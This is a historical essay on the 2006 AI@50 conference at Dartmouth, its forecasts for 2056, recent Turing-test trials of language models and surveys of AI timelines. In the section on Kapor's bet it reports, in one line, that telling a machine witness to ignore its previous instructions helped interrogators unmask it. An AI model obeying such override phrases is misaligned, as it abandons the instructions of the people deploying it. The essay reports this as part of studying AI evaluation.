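# AI@50: the 2006 Dartmouth conference and its forecasts for the next fifty years of artificial intelligence

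## What AI@50 was and what it was asked to do

AI@50 was a three-day conference at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, from 13 to 15 July 2006. Its full title was "The Dartmouth Artificial Intelligence Conference: The Next Fifty Years". It marked fifty years since the 1956 Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence, which gave the field its name and which historians usually take as its start. Five participants in the 1956 project returned: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Trenchard More, Oliver Selfridge and Ray Solomonoff. They shared the programme with about thirty other researchers. Speakers forecast where artificial intelligence would stand by 2056, and the audience voted on the same question by keypad.

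James Moor, a philosophy professor at Dartmouth, directed the conference and wrote the official report on it, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006). He gave the conference three objectives: to celebrate the 1956 project, to assess how far AI had progressed, and to project where the field was going or should be going.

### The 1956 project

In 1955 McCarthy was a young mathematics professor at Dartmouth. He and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been collecting papers for a book called *Automata Studies*, and he was disappointed that few of them dealt with making machines behave intelligently. He wanted the name of his next project to leave no doubt about its subject. In *The Dartmouth Workshop*, an account dated October 2006, he wrote that he had chosen "artificial intelligence" as the name "to nail the flag to the mast". The name also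 separated the project from "cybernetics", the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and from its formidable leader, Norbert Wiener.

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Shannon, Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to work together for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could, at least in theory, describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a well-chosen group to make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in a single summer. They conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to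 simulate the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of existing machines.

The foundation was wary. Robert Morison, its director of biological and medical research, found the subject hard to grasp and offered what he called "a modest gamble". The foundation paid about half of the $14,000 that Hertog (2026), in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, says was requested. Hertog thinks this was more than enough, but McCarthy said later in life that it came nowhere near the cost of keeping the whole group together all summer.

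Grace Solomonoff, Ray Solomonoff's widow, wrote the fullest history of those weeks, *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, using notebooks that he and More kept at the time. The project ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August. Ray Solomonoff listed twenty attendees, but only he, Minsky and McCarthy stayed throughout. Daily sessions drew between three and about eight people, and attendance stayed at four throughout the fifth week. On 7 August McCarthy asked the group about taking up chess as a common project. Selfridge and Rochester were willing but unenthusiastic, Minsky was "very much against" it, and the group did not pursue the idea.

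The summer produced no joint advance, but it produced, or at least encouraged, a good deal of separate work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom McCarthy remembered as the stars although they stayed only a few days, presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Minsky sketched a program for proving theorems in geometry, and Rochester took the idea back to IBM and put a new employee, Herbert Gelernter, to work on it. While listening to Alex Bernstein describe an unfinished chess program, McCarthy thought of alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping lines of play that cannot change the choice of move, but Bernstein was unconvinced. Ray Solomonoff wrote in his notes from that summer that the project "wasn't very suggestive", though it had shown him how poor most thinking in the field was.

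The founders were hardly more generous about the 1956 project in 2006. McCarthy told the AI@50 audience that it had not met his hopes for collaboration, because people came at different times and kept to their own research. Moor adds that the participants did not agree on a general theory of the field or a theory of learning. They did share the belief that computers could do intelligent things. McCarthy spoke about 1956 again on 16 July, the day after AI@50 closed, at a panel of AI's elders. According to Chao and Aggarwal's notes from the panel, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), he rated the project's symbolic role in establishing a field of research above any result presented at it, and said he had not expected this.

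Moor writes that the University of Rochester sent More to Dartmouth for two separate weeks that summer, but the sender was almost certainly Nathaniel Rochester. According to Grace Solomonoff, who interviewed More in 2011, Rochester was busy with IBM's new 704 computer and sent More, his student, in his place for three weeks. McCarthy's mailing list from September 1956 lists More at MIT.

### Who paid for AI@50, and what DARPA wanted

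AI@50 was easier to fund than the original 1956 workshop. The offices of Dartmouth's Dean of the Faculty and its Provost provided the first funds, and the Frederick B. Whittemore Foundation and the General Electric Foundation added to them. The largest known sum was $200,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). That is nearly thirty times what the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 workshop, or roughly four times after inflation. Moor said in the student newspaper's notice of the grant (The Dartmouth's *Daily Debriefing*, 2006) that the conference would concentrate on "those models and methodologies likely to yield progress", along with achievements in particular areas such as vision, reasoning and natural language.

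DARPA made the grant to George Cybenko, a Dartmouth engineering professor, and asked for a report of the proceedings in return. The report was to do three things:

1. Analyse progress on AI's original challenges over the first fifty years, and judge whether each had turned out easier or harder than people first thought, and why.
2. Record what the participants believed to be the main research challenges of the next fifty years, and identify the breakthroughs that meeting them would take.
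3. Relate those challenges and breakthroughs to developments in neighbouring fields: control theory, signal processing, information theory, statistics and optimisation.

This brief is more demanding than Moor's three objectives. A speaker can say where AI "should be going" without committing to much, but to answer DARPA's second question, participants would have had to name the missing pieces. Later readers could then have checked whether those pieces were found and whether they mattered.

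DARPA's money also paid for young researchers to attend. Moor told the student newspaper that the idea was to "kind of pass the torch". In the printed programme, Dartmouth College (2006) thanked the agency for making it possible to invite "twenty-five young post docs". Moor later mentioned several dozen graduate and postdoctoral students, so the group may have grown.

### The three days

Almost every session had the word "future" in its title. The one exception was Saturday morning's session on games.

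Thursday opened with talks by McCarthy, on what the founders had expected and done, and Minsky, on "The Emotion Machine". The next session, on models of thinking, featured Ron Brachman of Yahoo and Hector Levesque of Toronto, the Brown University mathematician David Mumford, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. After lunch Geoffrey Hinton and Simon Osindero, both of Toronto, and Richard Granger of Dartmouth spoke about networks modelled on the brain. Selfridge, Ray Solomonoff, Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT and Peter Norvig of Google then spoke about learning and search. The day ended with a preview of a documentary, *Mind in the Machine*, and a reception at which the five founders reflected on 1956. At some point during the conference More admitted that he had never liked either word in the name "artificial intelligence".

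Friday was the longest day. Rodney Brooks of MIT, Nils Nilsson of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft spoke first, on the general prospects of AI. The program then moved on to vision, reasoning, and language and cognition. At 4:15 p.m. the inventor Ray Kurzweil had a session to himself, "The Future of the Future". After dinner, Cybenko and Charles Holland of DARPA led a session on the trajectory of AI, which included DARPA's perspective.

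On Saturday, three specialists in computer games spoke first, including Jonathan Schaeffer of Alberta. Daniela Rus, a roboticist at MIT, and Sherry Turkle, who studied people's relationships with computers at MIT, discussed how humans would live alongside intelligent machines. In the afternoon, speakers presented papers that the organisers had selected from submissions, on subjects ranging from self-improving AI and machine ethics to survival after death as a "digital ghost".

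Surprisingly few of the talks had titles that suggested a forecast, given that the conference was about the next fifty years. Trenchard More spoke on the birth of array theory, his own mathematical work, and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon spoke on "Progress and Non-Progress" in computer vision. Only Kurzweil put a date in his title, for a talk on why "Turing test capability" could confidently be expected within a quarter of a century. Many of the other surviving predictions are answers the founders gave when asked directly what AI would be like in fifty years.

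### AI in 2006

The speakers could point to several successes. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Simon had once predicted a computer champion within ten years, and Moor observed that it had taken about forty. In 2005 a driverless car from Stanford had won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert. Rus reminded the audience that fifty years earlier there had been no robots in the modern sense, only fixed automata for particular jobs, whereas by 2006 robots vacuumed homes, explored the oceans and drove on Mars. Norvig gave the example of statistical methods that could translate Arabic into English with reasonable accuracy, even though nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic.

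The field's professional society, AAAI (2006), marked the anniversary with a list of less visible programs that were already earning money. General Electric had saved $44.5 million in five years with an AI system for its appliance help desk, and the Nasdaq stock exchange used another to read thousands of news stories a day for signs of irregular trading. The society admitted that the field's early hope of computers that understand spoken language was still only partly realised.

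Nearly all of these programs did only one thing. McCarthy complained that the chess programs "do not know that they are chess programs"; they mainly represented positions on a board, and none of the field's successes at particular tasks amounted to general common sense. Moor made a similar point to the student newspaper, The Dartmouth, in *AI conference returns to College after 50 yrs*. He said the early researchers had done some of the hard things quickly, but "some of the easy stuff it's almost impossible to accomplish". He gave the example of a machine that is told it is looking at a stairway but does not think of going up or down, because it lacks the background knowledge that people pick up over a lifetime and then forget they have.

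*Human-level AI* was one of two phrases used at AI@50 to name what was still missing. It means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. McCarthy, who used the phrase constantly, wrote in October 2006 that nobody had reached human-level AI, that it still required new ideas, and that there was no well-accepted, plausible plan for getting there. The speakers had no agreed test for it, so two people could give the same date for its arrival and have quite different machines in mind.

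The *Turing test* is more concrete. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. A judge converses by text with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. In the popular version, which Hertog repeats, five minutes of conversation are enough. An expert with an afternoon to question the machine is far harder to fool than a casual user with five minutes, so a forecast that machines will pass "the Turing test" means little until the forecaster specifies details such as the judge's expertise and the length of the conversation. Passing the test is also different from achieving human-level AI, since much intellectual work does not consist of conversation.

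### What record survives

No report answering DARPA's three questions appears to have been published, though Cybenko may have delivered one to the agency privately. Moor ended his account by referring readers to the conference website for "announcements of products resulting from AI@50", so he evidently expected more to come out.

Moor's account did come out, as five pages with photographs in the December 2006 issue of *AI Magazine*. It partly answers DARPA's first question, giving examples of progress but not judging which of the original challenges had proved easy or hard. On the second, it reports predictions but doesn't list breakthroughs. It addresses the third only in a few lines on how statistics had taken over language processing. Moor had more than three dozen presentations and events to cover and said he lacked the space to discuss each one. He gives most of the founders' forecasts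 a sentence or two each, generally in paraphrase, so it is hard to recover any conditions the speakers may have attached.

The talks are a better source, and Cybenko hosts videos of them on a Dartmouth website. Several speakers also posted a paper or slides, among them Russell, Ray Solomonoff, Kurzweil and the Stanford psychologist of machine learning Pat Langley. *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal that Moor edited, printed most of the submitted papers in 2007. The printed programme is reliable for titles and affiliations, but it was prepared before the event and omits Kristinn Thórisson, whose paper on integrated AI systems is among those in the journal. It includes a note thanking Turning Technologies, the Ohio company that supplied the voting system, which the organisers said they would use "extensively". Only three results of that voting have been published, and Moor's report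 does not mention the voting.

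## What the speakers forecast for 2056, and how the forecasts stand

Ray Kurzweil made the most confident forecast at AI@50, and the only one with a deadline well before 2056. Among the five founders, Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were close, while Trenchard More doubted that machines would ever match human imagination. Twenty of the fifty years have passed, enough time to judge one version of Kurzweil's forecast and to compare the others with progress so far.

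### Kurzweil: a machine that passes the Turing test by 2031

The quarter of a century that Kurzweil allowed for a machine to pass the Turing test ends in 2031. The day after his AI@50 talk he gave one with almost the same title at a different meeting, the AAAI Fellows' Symposium, where Chao and Aggarwal took notes. He may have put things differently at AI@50, but the notes give the steps of his argument:

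1. The power of information technology doubles every year. Any particular technology eventually reaches its limit, as shrinking transistors will, but another takes over. Kurzweil's candidate was three-dimensional molecular computing.
2. Brain scanning improves just as fast. Its spatial resolution doubles every year, and so does the amount of data about the brain.
3. Researchers can turn those data into working models. Kurzweil cited a simulation of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement, with more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses.
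4. The brain's design is simple enough to copy. The human genome comes to only 30 to 100 million bytes when compressed, so the plan for a brain must be far simpler than the finished organ.

Engineers would then have the hardware, and they would get the methods by copying the brain. Computing power that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2^25, or about 34 million, in 25 years, but by a factor of only about 5,800 if it doubles every two years.

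Kurzweil expected people to object that exponential growth always stops, as it did for rabbits in Australia. He replied that there are limits but they are not very limiting. It is less clear that more computing power brings more intelligence. Kurzweil took his AI@50 paper from his book *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' summary of the book, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, points out that his main prediction there does not mention software, although he seems to accept elsewhere that software must also improve substantially. The genome step in his argument is also weaker than it looks, since a genome does not produce a competent adult without years of experience.

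Many people at AI@50 disagreed with Kurzweil. Moor compared Kurzweil's forecast with Simon's chess prediction, which came true but took four times as long as promised. If Kurzweil were wrong by the same factor, the machine he forecast would arrive in about 2106. In Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, Kurzweil later recalled that the consensus at AI@50 was fifty years, while he was saying 23. He was describing the mood from memory, not reporting the result of the keypad vote.

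### Turing tests in 2025 and 2026

Machines began to pass a short version of the Turing test in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports those trials in full and adds a longer one. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to pick the human. If interrogators cannot tell them apart, they will pick the machine half the time. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online workers, and the analysis covered 1,023 games.

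The machines were mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text from statistical patterns in enormous amounts of writing. Jones and Bergen told some models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They gave the others some background information and told them only to convince the interrogator that they were human. The researchers also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, to check that interrogators could catch a weak machine. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

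| System | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta) | yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | no | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | no | 21% | – |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human almost three times in four. Jones and Bergen argue that this happened because interrogators compare each witness with a mental picture of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit the picture of a person better than an actual stranger does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they, like GPT-4.5, had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

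Few interrogators asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness to be human because it did *not* know something. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models had won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

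The 15-minute trial used only 205 online workers, and the machines still passed. Among online workers, LLaMa's figure fell from 65% at five minutes to 56% at 15. Its overall figure looks the same at both lengths because the five-minute average includes the students, who were harder to fool. The drop among online workers could easily be chance, but it would also be expected if extra time helps interrogators a little.

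In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a trial they ran in Finnish in May 2026 with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the model to fail, because its training data contained much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. The model passed. At the end, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. Judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human on 23 occasions and were right on only two.

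The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes rather than five, but the judges asked only about five questions each on average and were also answering another participant's questions. The trial had only 36 games, and the researchers counted any result that did not differ significantly from chance as a pass. Judges who could identify the human two times in three might well have produced such a result.

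Machines did much worse when they had to speak. *Human or Machine?*, a study from February 2026, tested spoken conversation, which Turing's text-only test leaves out. Judges accepted real English speakers as human 87% of the time and the best machine only 38% of the time. The systems included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which were already old by the end of that year.

Kurzweil's forecast came true six years early if the test is a few minutes of typing with an ordinary person. He expected reverse-engineering the brain to make this possible, but OpenAI did not build GPT-4.5 that way.

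### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil had already bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a much harder version of the Turing test before the end of 2029. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), each of three judges interviews one computer and three people by text, for two hours each. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and each interview is 24 times as long as one of Jones and Bergen's first games.

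The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

A three-member committee chooses the judges. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, take two of the seats, and the third member is meant to hold a middle position. Kapor's side can therefore press for judges who know how to expose a machine. The rules also require at least three trials in a session, but they do not make clear how many the computer must pass.

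Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that people would be able to tell a computer from a human because a computer has no body, senses or feelings. Kurzweil wanted machines to learn from scanned books, but Kapor answered that people learn mainly from experience, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit and has never been written down. He also doubted that copying the brain's information processing would be enough, because hormones help regulate emotion, which in turn helps regulate thought.

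The trials so far give this argument little support. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Typing nonsense, or telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions, worked better. Segersven and Henttonen found that questions about the physical world and the senses gave judges no advantage, although judges relied on them only 14 times. The best evidence for Kapor is an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen mention. The model knew the slang and facts of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

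That is roughly what Kapor had in mind, a judge who knows an experience firsthand and keeps asking about it. None of the larger trials used such judges for two hours at a time. Jones and Bergen suggest next trying tests of an hour or more, with experts and rewards for accuracy. A machine that strangers prefer to a real person might do well in the ranking, but with three years left for Kurzweil to win, it is still unknown whether one could pass as human through two hours of questioning by a determined expert.

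### Solomonoff, McCarthy and Minsky

Solomonoff was nearly as optimistic as Kurzweil. He told the AI@50 audience that really smart machines were not that far off, but he gave no date, so it is hard to say whether he was right. He considered the danger political, because computing gives individuals and governments a great deal of power, which they can misuse. He told The Dartmouth that he often thought about technology making weapons easier to produce. He hoped people would manage such dangers and that AI would help solve very hard problems, such as curing cancer or AIDS.

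Ray Solomonoff had worried about the misuse of power for more than half a century. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), Grace Solomonoff recalls that as a student at the University of Chicago he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, but nobody responded. The Turing-test results make at least one form of his worry concrete. Bergen warned that many people would like to use bots to get strangers' Social Security numbers or win their votes, and Jones and Bergen add that whoever controls such systems could gain influence over the people who rely on them. Like his, these are warnings about the misuse of power, not measurements of harm.

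McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not certain. He told Bradbury (2006), in *It's a no-brainer*, that he had hoped the 1956 project would make substantial progress on the problem. He said it had not, mainly because AI was much harder than people had expected. He also thought that humans were not yet very good at understanding intelligence.

When Bradbury asked how anyone would know that such a machine had arrived, McCarthy said that it would be able to answer the questions people want to ask about "the consequences of various policies, either personal or national". Bradbury took this for a description of the Turing test, but McCarthy wanted a machine that gave good advice, and a machine can seem human by pleading ignorance, as the San Diego trials showed. Chatbots in 2026 will answer almost any question about the consequences of a policy, but no imitation test measures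 whether the answers are good. McCarthy's forecast has thirty years left to run and looks sensible so far.

Minsky gave no date for significant progress, but he thought it needed a few bright researchers who would pursue their own good ideas instead of repeating their advisers' work. He lamented that too many students were going into start-ups or law. He also complained that researchers worked on whatever was popular and published only their successes, and he thought AI could not become a science until they published their failures too.

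A claim like this is hard to test, because one can usually find a few bright people behind an advance after it has happened. His complaint about start-ups has held up less well, since OpenAI began as a start-up and built the model that beat real people by the widest margin in the San Diego trials.

### Selfridge and More

Selfridge expected computers in 2056 to do more planning and to incorporate feelings and affect, but not to reach human level. If "incorporate feelings" means displaying them, machines could do so by 2025. Interrogators in the San Diego trials asked about emotions, opinions, humour and experiences in half of their games, but took GPT-4.5 for the human more often than not. Selfridge may instead have meant that machines would actually feel something, which no Turing test can settle.

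Selfridge's doubt about human-level AI is harder to judge, because a few minutes of small talk test very little of the intellectual work that people do. The San Diego trials gave his doubt modest support. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played a human well when given a description of the part, but they usually lost when told only to seem human. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". That weakness may not have lasted. For their Finnish trial, Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own instructions, which included leaving some sentences incomplete, forgetting details and not sounding like a textbook. With those instructions and a target length for each answer, the model passed.

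Trenchard More went further than Selfridge. He hoped machines would always remain under human domination and thought it very unlikely that they would ever match human imagination. Because the forecast about imagination has no end date, it can be refuted but not confirmed.

The strongest evidence against More's forecast comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

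People would readily call this method imaginative if a student had found it, but AlphaEvolve did not have to judge its own output. Humans chose the problem and supplied the test for scoring answers, and the system could then try one program after another and discard those that scored badly.

The result therefore counts against More where a program can check the answer, but his case is stronger where imagination includes deciding which questions are worth asking and which answers are interesting.

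### Turkle's warning

Sherry Turkle warned that people easily overlook the human side of technology. In her talk, which Dartmouth College listed as "From Building Intelligences to Nurturing Sensibilities", she said that if very sophisticated machines arrived, people would have to relate to them, and human vulnerability might then matter more than what the machines could do.

The Turing-test trials are better evidence for her warning than for most of the forecasts. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably helped people spot a machine. Even ELIZA, which is sixty years old and follows simple rules, fooled interrogators in nearly a quarter of the five-minute games. Some judged it human because it was rude or sarcastic and they did not think an AI would be. The interrogators all knew that one of their two partners was a machine. People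 get no such notice in ordinary life, so they are probably easier to fool than the trials suggest.

Dartmouth's next big anniversary conference, held in Hanover from 29 to 31 October 2026, was about the human side of AI. According to Dartmouth's *What Must Remain Human?*, the speakers discussed where AI improves human judgement, where it should never replace that judgement, who is accountable when AI fails, and what people lose because of it. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had paid for part of the 1956 project, also helped fund the conference.

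## The audience poll on human-level AI

The AI@50 audience was much less hopeful than McCarthy or Ray Solomonoff. On the first day, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Only 23 (19%) expected this by 2056, while 50 thought it would take longer and 50 thought it would never happen.

### The questions and the votes

Voters answered multiple-choice questions on wireless keypads. The organisers asked 12 questions on the first day, 17 on the second and 10 on the third. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who presented a paper at AI@50 and took part in the voting, later ran a survey with Nick Bostrom of Oxford. For comparison, they got the AI@50 results from Moor and Carey Heckman, a Dartmouth philosopher who had helped to organise the conference. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the results for three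 of the questions, all from the first day.

The third question of the day was when, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence".

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |
| Total | 123 | 100% |

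The poll's wording follows the conjecture in the 1955 proposal, which the organisers had also printed in the programme. Two in five voters at the fiftieth anniversary therefore doubted that anyone would ever put the field's founding idea into practice, though some may have accepted it in principle.

The fifth question was when people would understand the brain's basic operations, or "mental steps", well enough to simulate human thought on a machine.

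| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Today (we already understand enough) | 5 | 6% |
| Within 10 years | 11 | 12% |
| Within 25 years | 9 | 10% |
| Within 50 years | 19 | 21% |
| Within 100 years or more | 26 | 29% |
| Never | 19 | 21% |
| Total | 89 | 100% |

The sixth question asked the same thing about the brain's architecture, meaning the way the brain organises its own control.

| Answer | Votes | Share |
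|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 12 | 11% |
| 11 to 25 years | 15 | 14% |
| 26 to 50 years | 24 | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 44 | 40% |
| Never | 15 | 14% |
| Total | 110 | 100% |

Nearly half of the voters on each brain question (44 of 89, and 51 of 110) thought people would know enough by 2056, well over twice the share who expected machines to simulate all of human intelligence by then.

The usual account of the poll, AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), is wrong about the number of questions and out of date on the number of voters. It describes a "seven-question poll", but the conference had 39 questions, 12 of them on the first day. AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI, relied on a website that has since gone offline and may have shown only seven. AI Impacts also writes that it does not know how many people voted, although Müller and Bostrom had published the counts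 four years before the account was last updated in December 2020.

### Who voted

AI Impacts reports two doubts about the poll from Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), published on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One is that many of the voters were probably college students rather than experts.

The printed programme suggests that he was at least half right. Dartmouth College listed about 45 people who gave a talk, presented a paper or opened a session. Even if all of them had come on the first day and voted, about 78 of the 123 voters, nearly two-thirds, would have been there only to listen. But some of those listeners were graduate students and postdocs whose attendance DARPA had paid for, and they presumably knew the field much better than a passing undergraduate. The published totals do not separate the groups, so they do not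 show whether the invited speakers were more hopeful than the students.

Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, made a broader complaint about surveys of this kind. Attendance at AI@50 is not an objective way to choose experts, and the result shows only what the attendees thought. They were not too optimistic about AI, although one might expect people celebrating it to be.

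### What the question meant

Muehlhauser also worries that some voters may have taken the question about "every other aspect of human intelligence" to be partly about consciousness. A voter who believed that a machine could do everything a person does, but without feeling anything, might then have answered "never".

The sixth question allows a rough check on this. Only 15 of 110 voters said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. Suppose that those 110 people were all among the 123 who had voted on full simulation. Then 13 of the 123 skipped the sixth question. Now take the case that produces the least disagreement between the two answers, in which all 13 of those people, and all 15 who answered "never" about the brain, belonged to the 50 who answered "never" about full simulation. That still leaves

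50 − 15 − 13 = 22

people who thought that machines would never simulate all of human intelligence, yet gave a date, even if only "more than 50 years", for understanding the brain well enough to simulate human thought.

If the assumption holds, the true number was probably higher than 22. The published totals cannot confirm the assumption, because a few people may have voted on the sixth question after missing the third. Each such person lowers the minimum by one, so it would take 22 of them to reduce it to zero. Too few people answered the fifth question to calculate a similar minimum from it.

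At least some voters seem to have thought that human intelligence includes something that a simulation of human thought would leave out. That could be consciousness, emotion, or skills that depend on having a body. Other voters may have expected scientists to learn enough about the brain without anyone building the machine. The word "simulate" should also have made consciousness matter less, since a simulated feeling need not be a real one. The numbers are good evidence that the wording mattered, but they only weakly support consciousness as the reason.

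The word "earliest" is also ambiguous, because voters could take it to mean the soonest conceivable date or their best guess. A voter who thought 2040 just possible and 2070 likely could answer "26 to 50 years" on the first reading and "more than 50 years" on the second.

The keypads also let each person choose only one answer, with no way to give probabilities. If everyone had given machines a 40% chance of simulating human intelligence by 2056, and had voted for the outcome they thought more likely, nobody would have chosen a date before then. The 19% is therefore a share of voters, not the audience's estimate of the odds.

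### Which answers time has judged

The six people who answered "within 10 years" were wrong, because no machine came close to simulating all of human intelligence by July 2016. The other 117 votes are still undecided. The three people who chose 11 to 25 years have until 2031, which is also the deadline for the Turing-test forecast Kurzweil gave the day after the vote. The 14 who chose 26 to 50 years have until 2056, and the fifty who said "more than 50 years" will be wrong if such a machine arrives before then. A machine could also refute the fifty who said "never", but nothing can confirm their answer, and the same is true of More's doubt about imagination.

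The questions about the brain are harder to score, because people could understand enough about the brain years before anyone built a simulation that proved it. Engineers might also reach human-level AI without that understanding.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI, which would far exceed people at almost everything, may arrive as soon as 2027. If it did, and if it could also simulate every aspect of human intelligence, only three of the 123 voters would have picked the right period. Most surveys, however, give later dates.

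### Surveys before and after 2006

Researchers had been more hopeful in 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He asked how many years it would take for computers to show adult human-level intelligence. In the figures that Müller and Bostrom take from his graph, 1% said 10 years, 17% said 20, 19% said 50 and 25% said more than 50. So 37% expected it within fifty years, about twice the share at AI@50. The percentages add up to only 62%, so the share among people who gave an answer may have been nearer 60%.

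Michie's fifty years ended in 2022, and those forecasts failed. By 2006 many researchers had already grown cautious about such forecasts. Muehlhauser reviewed the history of AI predictions and found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early optimism had embarrassed the field. The AI@50 vote seems to reflect that caution.

Later surveys mostly asked for probabilities instead of a single answer. Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports much larger surveys from 2022 and 2023, whose participants had all recently published at leading AI venues. The newest figures come from a panel survey in April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

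| Survey | Who took part | What the machine must do | Year given for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 |
| 2026 | A standing panel of AI experts | Nearly all non-physical work, better than a leading professional | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

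Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level", which they thought too elusive and likely to put some people off, and asked instead about machines that could carry out human professions. Only 7 of the 170 respondents (4%) answered "never" when asked for the year by which such a machine would have a 50% chance of existing, whereas 41% voted "never" at AI@50. Part of that difference must come from who replied. The largest group, with 72 replies, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is not limited to particular tasks, and was committed to building it. The researchers also wrote to the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. The 29 who replied gave a median of 2050, ten years later than the survey as a whole.

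Grace and colleagues found that wording can change a forecast by decades, even among researchers from the same venues. In 2023 they asked some participants when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two milestones are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The form of the question also mattered. Participants who gave the probability for a fixed year put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who gave the year for a fixed probability put it 17 years away. The AI@50 audience chose from fixed periods on keypads, so their answers may have been later than they would have been to an open question.

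The move from 2060 to 2047 is more informative, because Grace and colleagues used the same definition in both years. The date had moved by only one year between their 2016 and 2022 surveys. In the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT, the researchers they surveyed brought the forecast forward by 13 years, little more than a year after the previous survey. The forecast for full automation of labour, the survey's name for the milestone about occupations, came forward by 48 years but remained in the next century.

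*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, as of early 2026, the most recent median from a large survey of experts was 2047. By then, central estimates from prediction markets and from models that extrapolate from growth in computing power were in the 2030s.

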